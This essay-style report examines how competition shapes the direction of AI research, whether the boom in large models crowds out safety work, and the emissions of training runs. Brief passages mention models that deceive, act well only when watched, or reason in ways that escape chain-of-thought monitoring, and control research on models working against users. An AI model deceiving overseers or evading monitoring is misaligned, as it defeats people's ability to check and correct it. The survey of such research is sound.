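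Acemoglu later made rough estimates, in *Distorted Innovation* (2023), of how far markets misdirect innovation in industrial automation, health care and energy. He found that the distortions can be substantial, though his estimates combine several causes, including pollution and differences in profit margins.

### Crowding into the best problem

Competition can also misdirect research when every problem is useful today. Suppose ten teams each choose between two problems, A and B. A solution to either is worth 100, and the first team to find it gets the full amount. Each team has a 30% chance of success on A and a 10% chance on B, independent of the other teams' results.

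If n teams work on A, the chance that they all fail is 0.7ⁿ, so the expected value of their work is 100 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). For m teams on B, it is 100 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ). Teams on the same problem are equally likely to succeed first, so each can expect an equal share of the expected value.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Value from A | Value from B | Total | Each team on A expects | Each team on B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
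| 10 | 0 | 97.2 | 0 | 97.2 | 9.7 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 106.0 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 94.2 | 19.0 | 113.2 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 91.8 | 27.1 | 118.9 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 88.2 | 34.4 | 122.6 | 14.7 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 83.2 | 41.0 | 124.1 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 76.0 | 46.9 | 122.8 | 19.0 | 7.8 |

If each team maximizes its own expected prize, nine end up on A and one on B. No team would gain by switching. Moving from A to B would cut a team's expected prize from 10.7 to 9.5, and moving from B to A would cut it from 10.0 to 9.7. The expected total with this split is 106. The best split is five and five, which gives 124, about 17% more.

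Teams choose the approach where they expect to collect the most, even if they would add more to the total by working on another. The ninth team on A expects to collect 10.7 but adds only 1.7 to the total, because it barely raises the chance of a solution. The other 9 comes from prizes that the first eight teams would otherwise have won. The same team would add 9.0 on B, where hardly anyone is working.

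*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that the same thing happens under much more general conditions, with many problems of different values and a fixed number of researchers. In a standard model of patent races, too many researchers work on "hot" problems, meaning those with the highest expected return for the effort, and too few on the rest. A problem may be hot simply because it is easy, even if it isn't important. An example is a small improvement to the current best neural network that is likely to earn a publication.

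By one rough calculation, the best allocation of researchers across problems produces at most about 20% more value than the competitive one if researchers choose a problem once and stay with it. The gap can be far larger if they move on after each discovery, because everyone else working on a solved problem has to start again elsewhere and because competing researchers rush too much.

Hopenhayn and Squintani illustrate why researchers rush to the same problem with an example of two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in a period, and two together have a 1/2 chance. If both start on the valuable problem, their expected combined gain over the two periods is 2.50. It rises to 2.55 if they start on different problems, because the valuable one will probably still be unsolved in the second period, when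 both can work on it. But if one researcher starts on the valuable problem, the other expects to gain 1.25 by joining and only 0.90 by working on the lesser one, so both start on the valuable problem.

Patents don't correct this bias either, because it arises in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model even though inventors there earn the full social value of what they invent. The cause is that nobody owns an unsolved problem and can limit how many people work on it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest grants, prizes or tax breaks for less crowded lines of research. The bias disappears in one special case, when a 1% increase in researchers always raises the chance of success by the same percentage, however many there already are.

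Firms may also race towards projects they can finish quickly. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms choose easy but less valuable inventions to finish before their rivals, and sometimes choose difficult ones because they can keep more of the benefit. Even if patents and prizes produce the right amount of research, they may therefore steer it towards the wrong inventions.

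Racing can get worse as a field becomes more lucrative and attracts more firms. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but each is worth half as much if the other already exists. Inventing the vaccine first therefore gives a total of 13, compared with 11 for the drug first, but a firm may still start with the drug if it is quicker to develop. When two firms compete, each has an even chance of also making the second invention, but with twenty firms that chance falls to one in twenty, so a firm's expected return depends almost entirely on being first.

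Bryan and colleagues estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic if research had been allocated in the best way. Most of this gap closed when they assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions. Firms therefore avoided vaccines mainly because they expected to capture too little of the benefit, and racing explained only a small part of the gap.

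Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and in this model fewer competitors means less racing. But even among a few labs, the fear of losing to a rival is strong, as OpenAI's reasoning about the frontier shows. The model also assumes that firms can see how hard and how valuable each project is, and AI firms often disagree about this.

### Credit for being first

Academic researchers compete mostly for recognition rather than profit. Under what sociologists call the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, which can lead researchers to spread out across different approaches.

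In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who can use either of two methods to find a molecule's structure. If every chemist picks the more promising method, nobody tries the other one. Chemists who want a prize also consider the competition, and will switch to the less popular method when it gives them a better chance of winning. In the ten-team example, the teams would produce 97 if they all picked the likelier problem, and competition for the prize raises this to 106.

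Competition can do better still when the main uncertainty is whether a method works at all. Suppose method A has at most a 60% chance of solving a problem, however many teams use it, method B has at most a 30% chance, and they can't both work. Each extra team closes about 39% of the gap between a method's current chance and its maximum. If all ten teams use A, the chance of a solution is 59.6%. If the teams compete for a prize, seven choose A and three choose B, which raises the chance to 81.5%. The best split, six and four, gives 83.0%, so competition achieves nearly all of the possible gain.

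Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the priority rule works best where a second discovery would add little to the first. This condition may not hold for AI paradigms. A second way to build a capable model could be very valuable if it used less energy or was easier to inspect, but its inventors might get little credit for matching what language models can already do. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) looks at how the rule can fail and considers several reasons why far too many researchers might join one programme.

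Kitcher identified another reason, which applies to large communities. A method may need a critical mass of people to have any chance of succeeding. A researcher who switches to it alone achieves nothing, so nobody switches, even if a group of fifty would do well. Kitcher's solution is for laboratory directors to switch their whole group. In AI, a start-up with a billion dollars can do the same by hiring enough people and getting enough chips at once to give an unpopular method a fair trial.

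Good communication can also make researchers settle on one approach too early. In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's models, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists test rival theories and share their results. When everyone sees every result, the group is sometimes less likely to find the better theory, because a few misleading early results can persuade everyone to abandon it. AI researchers share papers and benchmark scores online within days. Neural networks might have disappeared in the 1990s and early 2000s if a small group had not kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods.

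The race for credit has drawbacks even when it spreads researchers well across approaches. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule discourages researchers from repeating each other's experiments, and that the case for the rule depends on findings being reliable. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom* reports that scientists who race to publish produce lower-quality work.

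### When convergence is efficient

Small changes to the ten-team example can make full convergence the best outcome. If a team's chance on B is 1% instead of 10%, the tenth team adds 1.2 to the total by working on A and would add only 1.0 by working on B. All ten teams should then work on A, and they will do so out of self-interest. Someone who thinks large AI models are far more promising than any rival approach can therefore fully accept these models of how teams choose and still see no problem with convergence.

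The example also assumes that A and B are separate problems, each worth solving. If they are two methods for solving one problem, and each team's chance of success is still independent of the others', the best plan is again to put everyone on A. Ten teams on A have a 97.2% chance of solving it, while nine on A and one on B have 96.4%. Splitting the teams between methods then helps only if teams that use the same method tend to fail together, as in Kitcher's case where the method itself may not work. So the argument for variety in AI is stronger if large models have a flaw that more work on them can't fix, or if other approaches would be good at different things.

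Markets may still neglect different approaches when everyone wants the same result. *The road not taken* finds that in a large class of economic models, firms always invest too little in different ways of improving a production process. The finding applies to firms that sell identical products, a description that only partly fits AI companies.

When a problem needs a critical mass of effort, concentration works better instead. If each problem in the ten-team example needed at least eight teams, the five-and-five split would solve neither. Training a leading model also needs critical mass, because ten labs with a tenth of the chips each could not do what one lab can do with all of them. Bryan and colleagues note that when doubling the effort on a project at least doubles its rate of success, it is always best to work on one project at a time.

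Researchers also have a reason to work on the same approach because knowledge accumulates. Those who use similar AI models can apply one another's discoveries immediately, while those who work on a very different kind of system may have to rediscover them. In Acemoglu's model, each improvement builds on the last, which limits how much variety is desirable even if only society's interests matter.

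Shared tools save money as well. Suppose each approach needs $100 million of software, test sets and training courses before anyone can use it, and each project then costs $10 million. Twenty projects cost $300 million within one approach and $600 million if spread over four. That $600 million would pay for fifty projects within a single approach. Whether variety is worth giving up thirty projects depends on how likely one of the other three approaches is to turn out much better.

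Acemoglu points out that even several cases in which more variety in research would have led to better results don't show that variety was a good bet at the time. We remember neglected ideas that later succeeded, such as neural networks, much better than those that deserved neglect.

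## Does spending on large models crowd out work on reliability, interpretability and trustworthiness?

Since 2019, published safety research has grown much faster than AI research as a whole, so the boom in large models has not shrunk it. But most university researchers have too few chips to test new ways of training large models, and few papers cover the harm models do once people are using them. Markets may also underfund safety research for reasons that have little to do with how much companies spend on large models.

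### The original claim

The best-known version of the crowding-out argument is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). The largest language models had grown from a few hundred million adjustable values to 1.6 trillion in about two years. Among other things, Bender and colleagues worried about "misdirected research effort", because researchers were spending a lot of time measuring how well BERT, an early Google language model, and its successors did on tests of language understanding. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT. They argued that the same researchers could have worked instead on methods that try to capture meaning, or on systems that learn from datasets small enough for people to check, which would also suit more languages.

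Both alternatives are rival approaches rather than safety research. But Bender and colleagues also wanted researchers to spend less time raising scores and more time finding out how models achieve them, which is interpretability work. They wanted developers to document training data and look for possible harms before building a system, which bears on trustworthiness. The shift of papers towards neural networks and language models is good evidence that other ways of building AI now get a smaller share of research, but it is less clear that the share for understanding and checking AI has shrunk.

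Later progress has weakened part of the argument. Bender and colleagues thought that language models handled only the form of language, and that some high scores came from accidental clues in the tests, so all this effort might bring the field no closer to machines that understand language. By 2026, Pachocki was describing language models that operate computers and carry out research projects. Work on large models has clearly been productive, but it can still crowd out other research, because the people doing it are unavailable for anything else.

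### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out is a fall in one kind of work caused by more resources going to another. It is easy to confuse with slower growth. Suppose a field publishes these numbers of papers before and after a boom in large models:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability papers | 900 | 4,500 |
| Safety papers | 100 | 300 |
| Safety's share | 10% | 6.25% |

Safety's share has fallen by more than a third, but three times as many people may be working on it. Whether the boom crowded out safety work depends on how much there would have been without the boom. If there would have been 400 safety papers instead of 300, the boom prevented 100. If there would still have been only 100, because nobody worries much about the safety of weak models, the boom added 200.

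Nobody can observe how much safety work would have happened without the boom in large models, so the evidence has to be indirect. Strong signs of crowding out would be a fall in safety work, chips or people visibly moving from safety to capability research, or safety projects that researchers wanted to do but dropped because the resources went elsewhere. Large training runs can displace individual projects. Google paused some research for about three months in 2024 because of one, though the paused work wasn't necessarily safety research.

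Crowding out also requires a resource whose supply is hard to increase. This is true of chips and experienced researchers, at least for a few years, but less true of money.

### Money

Safety funding from outside AI companies is rising, and foundations expect to grant about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Most of the money behind large models comes from companies and investors who want a profit. If they had not spent it on data centres, they would probably have put it into other businesses rather than interpretability grants. Some people who became rich from the boom now plan to give money to safety work.

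Crowding out is more likely in public research funding, because a government research budget is usually fixed for the year and a grant for a language-model project can't also pay for other work. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied about 6,000 conference papers on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted for many tasks. Among the papers that named a type of funder, about 85% had money from government, 29% from companies and 10% from foundations, and some had more than one type. But only about 15% of the papers gave details of their funding. Some of them also study security or ways to explain a model's answers, so part of this public money pays for research on trustworthiness.

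### Compute and access to models

University researchers have far fewer chips than frontier labs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. An experiment that takes one day on 1,000 GPUs would take 250 days on four, if it could run on them at all. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes commercial cloud computing for leading-edge research as "prohibitively expensive".

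Academics studied large models despite this shortage. Hao and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers about foundation models at eight conferences rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight throughout the period. Researchers managed this mainly by studying models that others had trained. Nearly half of the papers were about inference, and only 13% were about the first, most expensive stage of training. Papers on that stage used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Security papers used somewhat fewer than papers on other subjects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

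The shortage therefore affects some kinds of safety research much more than others. A researcher with a few GPUs can test how reliably a finished model answers medical questions, or look for the parts of a small model that store a fact. But they can't find out whether a different way of training a very large model would make it safer, because that requires training one.

These figures probably understate how much compute researchers use. Only about 17% of the papers reported how many GPUs the work took. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer. Some said they had left experiments out of the final version. A survey of published papers also misses projects that researchers never attempted because they lacked the chips.

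More compute is associated with more citations, but well-equipped institutions also tend to have better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences. Researchers with four GPUs can still do influential work.

It is hard to tell how much of the shortage is due to crowding out, because none of these studies estimates how many chips universities would have had without the boom. Universities could never have afforded to train today's frontier models, whatever companies did. But companies are buying nearly every advanced chip the industry can make, which keeps prices high for everyone else.

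Outside researchers also lack full access to companies' models, a problem that more chips would not solve. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only the companies can see how people use their products, which incidents they have recorded and how the models did on internal tests. Outsiders can usually send questions to a company's model, but they can't see the numbers inside it, which most interpretability research needs. So researchers turn to models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama models were the most used in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied. Findings about Llama may not hold for the models behind the most popular chatbots.

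### People

Most new AI PhDs in North America were already going into industry by 2020. Companies also hire established academics, and many researchers hold posts at both a university and a company, as Klinger and colleagues note. When a researcher leaves, a university can lose more than that person's work, because software and models from academic projects often stop working after the people who built them are gone.

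When researchers move to industry, safety research shrinks only if they do less of it there. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. About 16% of the company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the university papers. On these figures, a researcher who moves from Stanford to Anthropic or Google DeepMind is at least as likely to publish on safety as before. But companies keep much of their best capability research secret, so safety makes up a smaller share of all their work than of their published papers.

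Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses public information to estimate what share of employees at five large AI companies work on safety teams. The estimates range from under 1% at one company to under 5% at another. These are shares of all employees, including salespeople and product engineers. If a company has 3,000 employees and 60 of them are safety researchers, 2% of its staff work on safety. But if only 600 of the employees do research, 10% of its researchers work on safety.

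The figures don't show whether safety teams would be larger if companies spent less on capability research. A smaller company might have a smaller safety team. Researchers' publications are the best evidence that they have not abandoned safety.

### What conferences accept

In July 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reported a count of safety papers among all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

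| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, while the total number of papers at the conferences grew a little over fourfold. The biggest jump in safety papers came after ChatGPT's release, when spending on large models was also rising fastest. The conferences published 5,630 more papers in 2025 than in 2023, and safety papers accounted for 643 of that increase, or 11%. If spending on large models were crowding out safety research, we would expect safety's share of papers to have fallen as spending rose.

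Interpretability is the largest group, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. Alignment training has 457 papers, adversarial robustness has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults, has 286.

Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, and no other philanthropic funder on the list appears in more than ten. So most of the newcomers seem to be ordinary machine learning researchers whom no safety funder recruited.

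Titles and abstracts are limited evidence of what a paper is about. As safety became a popular subject, some researchers may have started to describe work as "safety" that they would have called "robustness" in 2019. But relabelling would have to be very common to explain the trend. Even if half of the 2026 safety papers were old kinds of work under a new name, safety's share would still be about 4%, more than ten times its share in 2019. The language model also can't have mislabelled many papers as safety in 2019, because it gave that label to only nine of that year's 2,701 papers, or 0.3%.

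The boundary between safety and neighbouring fields matters more, because the post gives yearly figures only for safety. A study of how a language model represents lies might count as safety, while a method for explaining a hospital's image classifier would probably count as explainability. The figures show that interpretability grew as a branch of safety research, but not whether work on everyday reliability, explainability and fairness grew or shrank.

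Broader definitions produce much higher article counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* includes in AI safety research on making systems work as intended in real conditions with few side effects. The same organisation's *Who cares about trust?* reports about 30,000 articles on AI safety in five years, and a similar number on trustworthy AI, where privacy, explainability and robustness are prominent topics. That is about 13 times the conference count over eight years, partly because the organisation's data covers far more journals and conferences.

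Much of what safety researchers write also does not appear in conference papers. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers are about control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Control researchers publish a lot of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts.

### Risks that appear after release

Strauss and colleagues make the most detailed case that researchers neglect some important risks. They searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers in their sample for words related to high-risk uses and to problems that arise after a company releases a model. Papers containing these words made up 4% of company research and 6% of university research. The table gives some of the numbers. A paper counts as a fraction when only some of its authors belong to the group.

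| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False or inaccurate answers | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies did, but more than six times as many on misinformation. The companies nearly matched the universities on false or inaccurate answers, which drive customers away. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection were about moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both.

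Company research on bias has also declined, and academics now do most of the work on it. This matters because company papers tend to get more attention from other researchers. Those in the collection averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid these subjects partly because a published study of a product's harms could help someone sue them. They also blame concern about existential risk, which leads researchers to look for danger in the model itself rather than in how people use it. If they are right, alignment research is crowding out other safety work, and a larger total for "safety" could hide the loss.

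The evidence that these subjects are neglected is stronger than the evidence that spending on large models crowds them out. Publication counts can understate the work being done, because a company may study misinformation closely and publish nothing, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, since universities don't sell chatbots and still devoted only 6% of their papers to these subjects. Lack of access to data about real use probably explains some of the neglect. Many of these problems hardly existed before chatbots, so research on them has had little chance to decline.

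### Why markets may underfund safety anyway

Safety research can be underfunded even if nothing crowds it out. One reason is that labs can benefit from research they didn't pay for. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five labs. It is worth $20 million to them together, but no lab will pay for it alone if the others can read the results for free. Cutting capability spending would not give any lab more reason to fund the study.

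Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the problem is worst for exploratory research, such as work on a new way of building AI that is safe by design, because it has high upfront costs and competitors can easily copy the ideas. Small improvements to existing methods suffer less because they quickly make a product better. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so the argument suits the company's business, although the company did not fund the research.

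Trout also expects markets to deal fairly well with frequent faults. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers from its rivals. A company that makes a rare disaster less likely may see no benefit for years, and could lose customers to its rivals in the meantime. A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 million. It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than $10 million on prevention.

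In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers thought safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included work on biased AI. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But the survey measured opinions, and the different examples may have made people think of a different subject.

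#### A model of who pays

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and competes for customers.

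An agency's cost for each booking is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the agency's safety data. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data suit the agency's task. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much poor safety training adds to that cost, and β is how quickly more data reduce accidents.

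For example, suppose there are ten agencies, ρ is 0.5 and every unit of data costs the same. Each agency wants a safety level, k + √n, of 6.

| | Provider's data | Safety level from the provider | Data each agency adds | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for everyone together | 25 | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| What the provider chooses | 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 41.25 |

The provider's data help all ten agencies at once, so it would be cheapest for the provider to do most of the work. But with subscription fees and half the bargaining power, the provider collects only half of what its data save the agencies, so it does only a quarter of the best amount of work. The agencies make up the difference and their chatbots are just as safe, but the total cost is about 18% higher. All ten would gain by paying the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

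In other cases the agencies add no data of their own, because the provider has already reached the level they would have chosen. If the provider invests too little in these cases, nobody makes up the difference, and every chatbot is less safe.

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But competition also cuts their profits, which can reduce what they spend on safety overall.

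Tsoy's model covers common, fairly small accidents and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more data reliably make accidents rarer, which may not hold for an AI system that behaves well only when it is being watched. The result that competition encourages safety therefore applies much better to accidents involving travel agents' chatbots than to the dangers that most alignment researchers worry about.

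### How capability research can help safety

Work on large models also gives safety researchers something to study. Adversarial robustness was the largest group of safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The number of papers on monitoring, deception by models and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost zero. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, only becomes necessary once models are capable enough that they might.

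Pachocki gives two examples of safety and capability advancing together, reinforcement learning from human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another model can check these steps for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in these steps, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide anything. The method became possible only because researchers had made models better at reasoning.

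Capability research gave OpenAI one of its main safety tools, but further progress is making that tool less useful. Pachocki reports that newer models are better at controlling their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages.

Pachocki leads research at a company that spends heavily on capability, and the idea that safety depends on general progress helps justify that spending. But the same essay concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Safety researchers may need strong models to study, but not always stronger ones than they already have. Interpretability researchers still can't fully explain models that are several years old.

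### When safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether apparent progress on safety is really progress on capability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on several general tests, and checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

This example with invented scores shows what they were looking for:

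| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 55 | 58 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 75 |
| D | 85 | 86 | 50 |

The models rank in exactly the same order on the truthfulness test as on capability, so the rank correlation is 1. The correlation between capability and resistance to misuse is 0. A company could raise its truthfulness score just by training a more capable model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

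"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including a widely used test of truthfulness, rose closely with models' general capability. Scores on others, such as tests of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, were much less closely related to capability. On some measures of danger, including knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, more capable models scored worse.

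The finding partly supports the idea that capability and safety go together. If a more capable model makes fewer false statements, its users benefit, even if the developer doesn't call the work safety research. But the finding also means that a rising safety score is poor evidence that a company has put any effort into safety. Separate safety research matters most for properties that don't improve as models get more capable, so crowding it out would do the most damage there. The conference count can't isolate research on those properties. For example, its 457 papers on alignment training may include methods that mainly make models more helpful.

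## How do the environmental costs of training enter these decisions?

Training a large model uses a lot of electricity and causes substantial carbon emissions, but even if labs had to pay for those emissions, the bill would be small compared with the cost of the chips. Environmental concerns affect AI companies more when a grid operator can't connect a new data centre or a local government won't allow one. These limits affect where and when a company can add chips much more than which methods it uses them for.

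### How to calculate a training run's footprint

The basic calculation has two steps:

energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. An overhead of 1.2 means cooling and other building systems add 20% to the electricity the equipment uses. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide that power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply, so it is high where they burn a lot of coal and gas.

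Suppose a lab runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and each chip draws 1 kilowatt. The chips use 10,000 × 1 × 2,400 = 24 million kWh. Multiplying by the overhead of 1.2 gives 28.8 million kWh, or 28.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the grid emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the run emits 11,520 tonnes.

These values are realistic. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the power use of an Nvidia H100 chip under heavy load at about 600 watts. Morrison and colleagues multiply this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, which gives just over 1 kilowatt. Their data centre in Texas had an overhead of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh.

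A fuller estimate also includes manufacturing, which is much harder to measure because chip makers don't publish the figures. Morrison and colleagues allow 0.013 kg of carbon dioxide per chip-hour, which would add 312 tonnes to the example. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, model the whole server and find that manufacturing typically accounts for 23% of a training run's total emissions. That would add about 3,400 tonnes, eleven times the first estimate. The share ranged from 12% to 58% across the models they studied, and tends to be higher where the electricity is clean.

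Water use depends on the power stations and the cooling system. The power stations that supplied Morrison and colleagues consumed about 1.29 litres per kWh, or about 37 million litres for the example. Their data centre recirculates its cooling water and consumes almost none itself. A data centre that cools by evaporation would use more water for the same training run.

Developers often don't disclose how long a training run took or how many chips it used, so outsiders estimate the total arithmetic and divide it by the chips' speed. Morand and colleagues found that chips typically reach about 27% of their top speed in training. At that rate, a run that needs 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, on chips that can each do at most 10¹⁵ a second, takes about 24 million chip-hours, as in the example. Such estimates can be well off. For the open model BLOOM, Morand and colleagues' method gave 220 tonnes, compared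 with 50 to 80 in other estimates, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity supply.

### What a carbon price would change

At $2 per chip-hour, the 24 million chip-hours in the example cost $48 million. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add about $1.15 million, or 2.4%. The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Emissions (tonnes) | Carbon charge | Cost of chips | Charge as a share of cost |
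|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 11,520 | $1.15m | $48m | 2.4% |
| Cheaper chips, at $1.50 an hour | 11,520 | $1.15m | $36m | 3.2% |
| Gas power on site, overhead of 1.45 | 22,272 | $2.23m | $48m | 4.6% |
| Cheaper chips and gas power | 22,272 | $2.23m | $36m | 6.2% |
| Very clean grid | 576 | $0.06m | $48m | 0.1% |

The lower chip price is the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu (2026) use in their estimates for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The gas figures, including emissions of 0.64 kg per kWh, are the default assumptions in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*. The last row uses 0.02 kg per kWh, about what the world's cleanest grids emit.

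A carbon price would therefore have little effect on a lab's choice of method. A rival method that needed half as many chip-hours would save $24 million on chips and less than $0.6 million in carbon charges. A lab that had turned down the saving on chips would be unlikely to switch because of the carbon charges. The carbon price would have to be about $4,200 a tonne to double the cost of the original run.

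Environmental costs could have more effect on where a lab trains its models. Moving the run in the example to a very clean grid would cut its electricity emissions by 95% without changing the research.

### The first estimates and Green AI

Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum drew wide attention to the environmental impact of training in 2019. In their most famous example, they estimated that a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs for a network, produced about 284 tonnes of emissions, roughly as much as five cars produce over their lifetimes.

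In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues reported that emissions from Google's search for model designs were about 88 times lower than first estimated. The search had tested its designs on a small model, and Google's chips and data centre were more efficient than the estimate assumed. Most of the team worked for Google, whose emissions were in question, but they also had records that outsiders lacked.

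Around the same time, "Green AI", by Roy Schwartz and colleagues, proposed that researchers report a method's efficiency as well as its accuracy. Benchmarks had come to reward accuracy alone. If papers also reported how much compute each result took, a method that scored one point lower but used a tenth of the compute could count as an advance.

Developers still rarely report the environmental costs of training. Hugging Face added an emissions field to its model pages in 2022, but developers have filled it in for less than 0.2% of the models (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Carbon*). Morand and colleagues looked at 897 notable AI systems and found both the length of the training run and the number of chips for only 15% of them.

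### Emissions from recent models

Stanford HAI has estimated the training emissions of some well-known models.

| Model | Year | Estimated emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 588 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2024 | 597 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 59,200 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 |

Training Grok 4 produced roughly the lifetime emissions of more than a thousand cars. It may have emitted more than training 5,227 popular open models on Hugging Face combined. Wang and colleagues estimate the total for those models at 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000.

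These figures are uncertain, particularly for models whose developers publish little. Morand and colleagues estimate GPT-4's electricity use at 32.8 GWh and its emissions at about 15,000 tonnes, almost three times Stanford HAI's estimate. Manufacturing accounts for only about 3,300 tonnes of the difference.

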